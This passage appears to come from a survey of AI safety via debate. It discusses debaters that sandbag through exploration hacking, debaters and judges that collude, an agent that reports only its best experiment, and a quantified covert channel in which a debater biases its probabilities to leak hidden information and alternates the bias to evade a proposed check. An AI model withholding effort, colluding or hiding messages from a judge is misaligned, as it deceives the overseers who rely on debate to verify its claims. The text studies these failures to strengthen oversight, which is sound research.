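### Withheld effort and collusion

Exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids high-reward strategies, makes training level off just as an equilibrium would, so diminishing returns are poor evidence that a model is doing its best. A trained Bob who withholds good objections lets false claims through. The system is less useful when Alice withholds her best arguments, but an honest Bob still exposes her lies at the rate proved for him.

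An experiment by Kenton and colleagues gives modest grounds for optimism. They instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and at first she did. Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and she became about as accurate as an Alice who had never received it. The researchers call this a relatively mild test. Alice was following a prompt rather than pursuing a goal of her own, and she didn't try to protect the behaviour from training.

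Debaters collude when they withhold effort jointly. Bob leaves Alice's lies unchallenged and gives up reward that he could have won. A zero-sum payoff discourages this, but less directly when one model plays both roles. In the DeepMind experiment, Alice received $r$ and Bob received $1-r$, so the model's total reward was always 1, whether its two roles competed or colluded. Training encouraged competition by sampling several replies at the same point in a debate and reinforcing those that did better for the player making them. This method can't reinforce effective objections by Bob if the model never produces any.

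Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. They plan to start with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude, and to train them so that they don't benefit from colluding. This is more plausible than using debate to check models that already share hidden aims, but it requires developers to have evidence about the models before debate training begins.

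The judge could collude too. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers a model that is supposed to predict human verdicts but misrepresents them to help the agent. None of the theorems rules this out, because they all assume an oracle that answers honestly.

### When Bob knows less than Alice

Only the sampling protocol works with a Bob who knows nothing about the subject, while free-form debate depends heavily on what he knows. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of stronger debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles, without training any of them. In three pairs, Bob was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and adding him substantially improved the judge's verdicts, mostly by stopping it from approving wrong answers. In the other two pairs, Bob was no better than the judge, and adding him made no measurable difference.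 Those judges also did less of their own checking after reading his critique. In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they describe what separates the two groups as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

Bob can know the truth and still fail to convince the judge. In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues gave Bob the correct verdicts during training. He learned to classify Alice's solutions fairly well when rewarded for that, but made only slow progress when his reward depended on persuading the judge.

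When one model plays both roles, Bob has Alice's general knowledge but not what she learned while working on the task. In the DeepMind experiment, Bob saw her written solution but not her private reasoning, which Irving had suggested letting him see as a safeguard for prover–estimator debate. The gap is larger when Alice is a research agent. If she runs twenty experiments and reports only the best one, a Bob who reads only the paper can't know about the other nineteen. A random check doesn't help if the person who settles the last question can't see the records either. Every protocol therefore needs the experiment logs, or some other trusted record of what the agent did.

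### What else a debate tells the judge

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even if all of this works and the judge reaches the right verdict, Alice may still influence what the judge believes about other things. If the question is whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, she can choose evidence that proves it is and also suggests that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge then answers the question correctly but also forms an opinion about the cause, which nobody debated.

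Holland and colleagues show how this can happen in the noisy version of doubly-efficient debate, where Alice states a probability at each step. She raises every probability by a small amount $\Delta$ if a hidden statement is true, and lowers every probability by $\Delta$ if it is false. As long as $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, an honest Bob very rarely objects, and Alice's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the procedure $M$ answers yes. Meanwhile, the information that the transcript reveals about the hidden statement grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, until nothing is left to reveal.

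This channel is slow. In the protocol's easiest case $d$ is 150, so $\Delta$ has to stay below 0.042 percentage points, and revealing most of one yes-or-no fact takes millions of steps. Alice can communicate much faster if she can choose between correct answers. In another example, she searches a list for any marked item. If she favours the first half of the list when the hidden statement is false and the second half when it is true, even one correct answer gives a hint about whether the statement is true.

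Even with an honest strategy that beats every opponent, a debater may still be free to choose among winning arguments. In the sampling protocol, Alice may have many stable arguments for the same true claim, and any of them wins her every run. Rewarding wins can't steer her towards the argument with the fewest side effects, so any other aim she has could determine which one she uses.

It is unclear how strongly debates affect people's other beliefs. Carro and colleagues asked some judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered. The judges' accuracy on that claim was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The debaters weren't trying to influence beliefs about the related claim.

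Holland and colleagues propose a partial remedy for the probability channel. Bob may also object if Alice's probabilities have been off in the same direction, on average, over the last $W$ rounds. This exposes a steady bias of about $1/(d\sqrt W)$, so catching biases below $1/(16d)$ takes a window longer than 256 rounds. Settling the objection also takes the judge more work, because the judge has to check the whole window. Alice could still get around the check by shifting her probabilities up in odd rounds and down in even rounds to send one message, and the reverse to send the other. Her deviations would average out, but anyone who knew the pattern could read the message.
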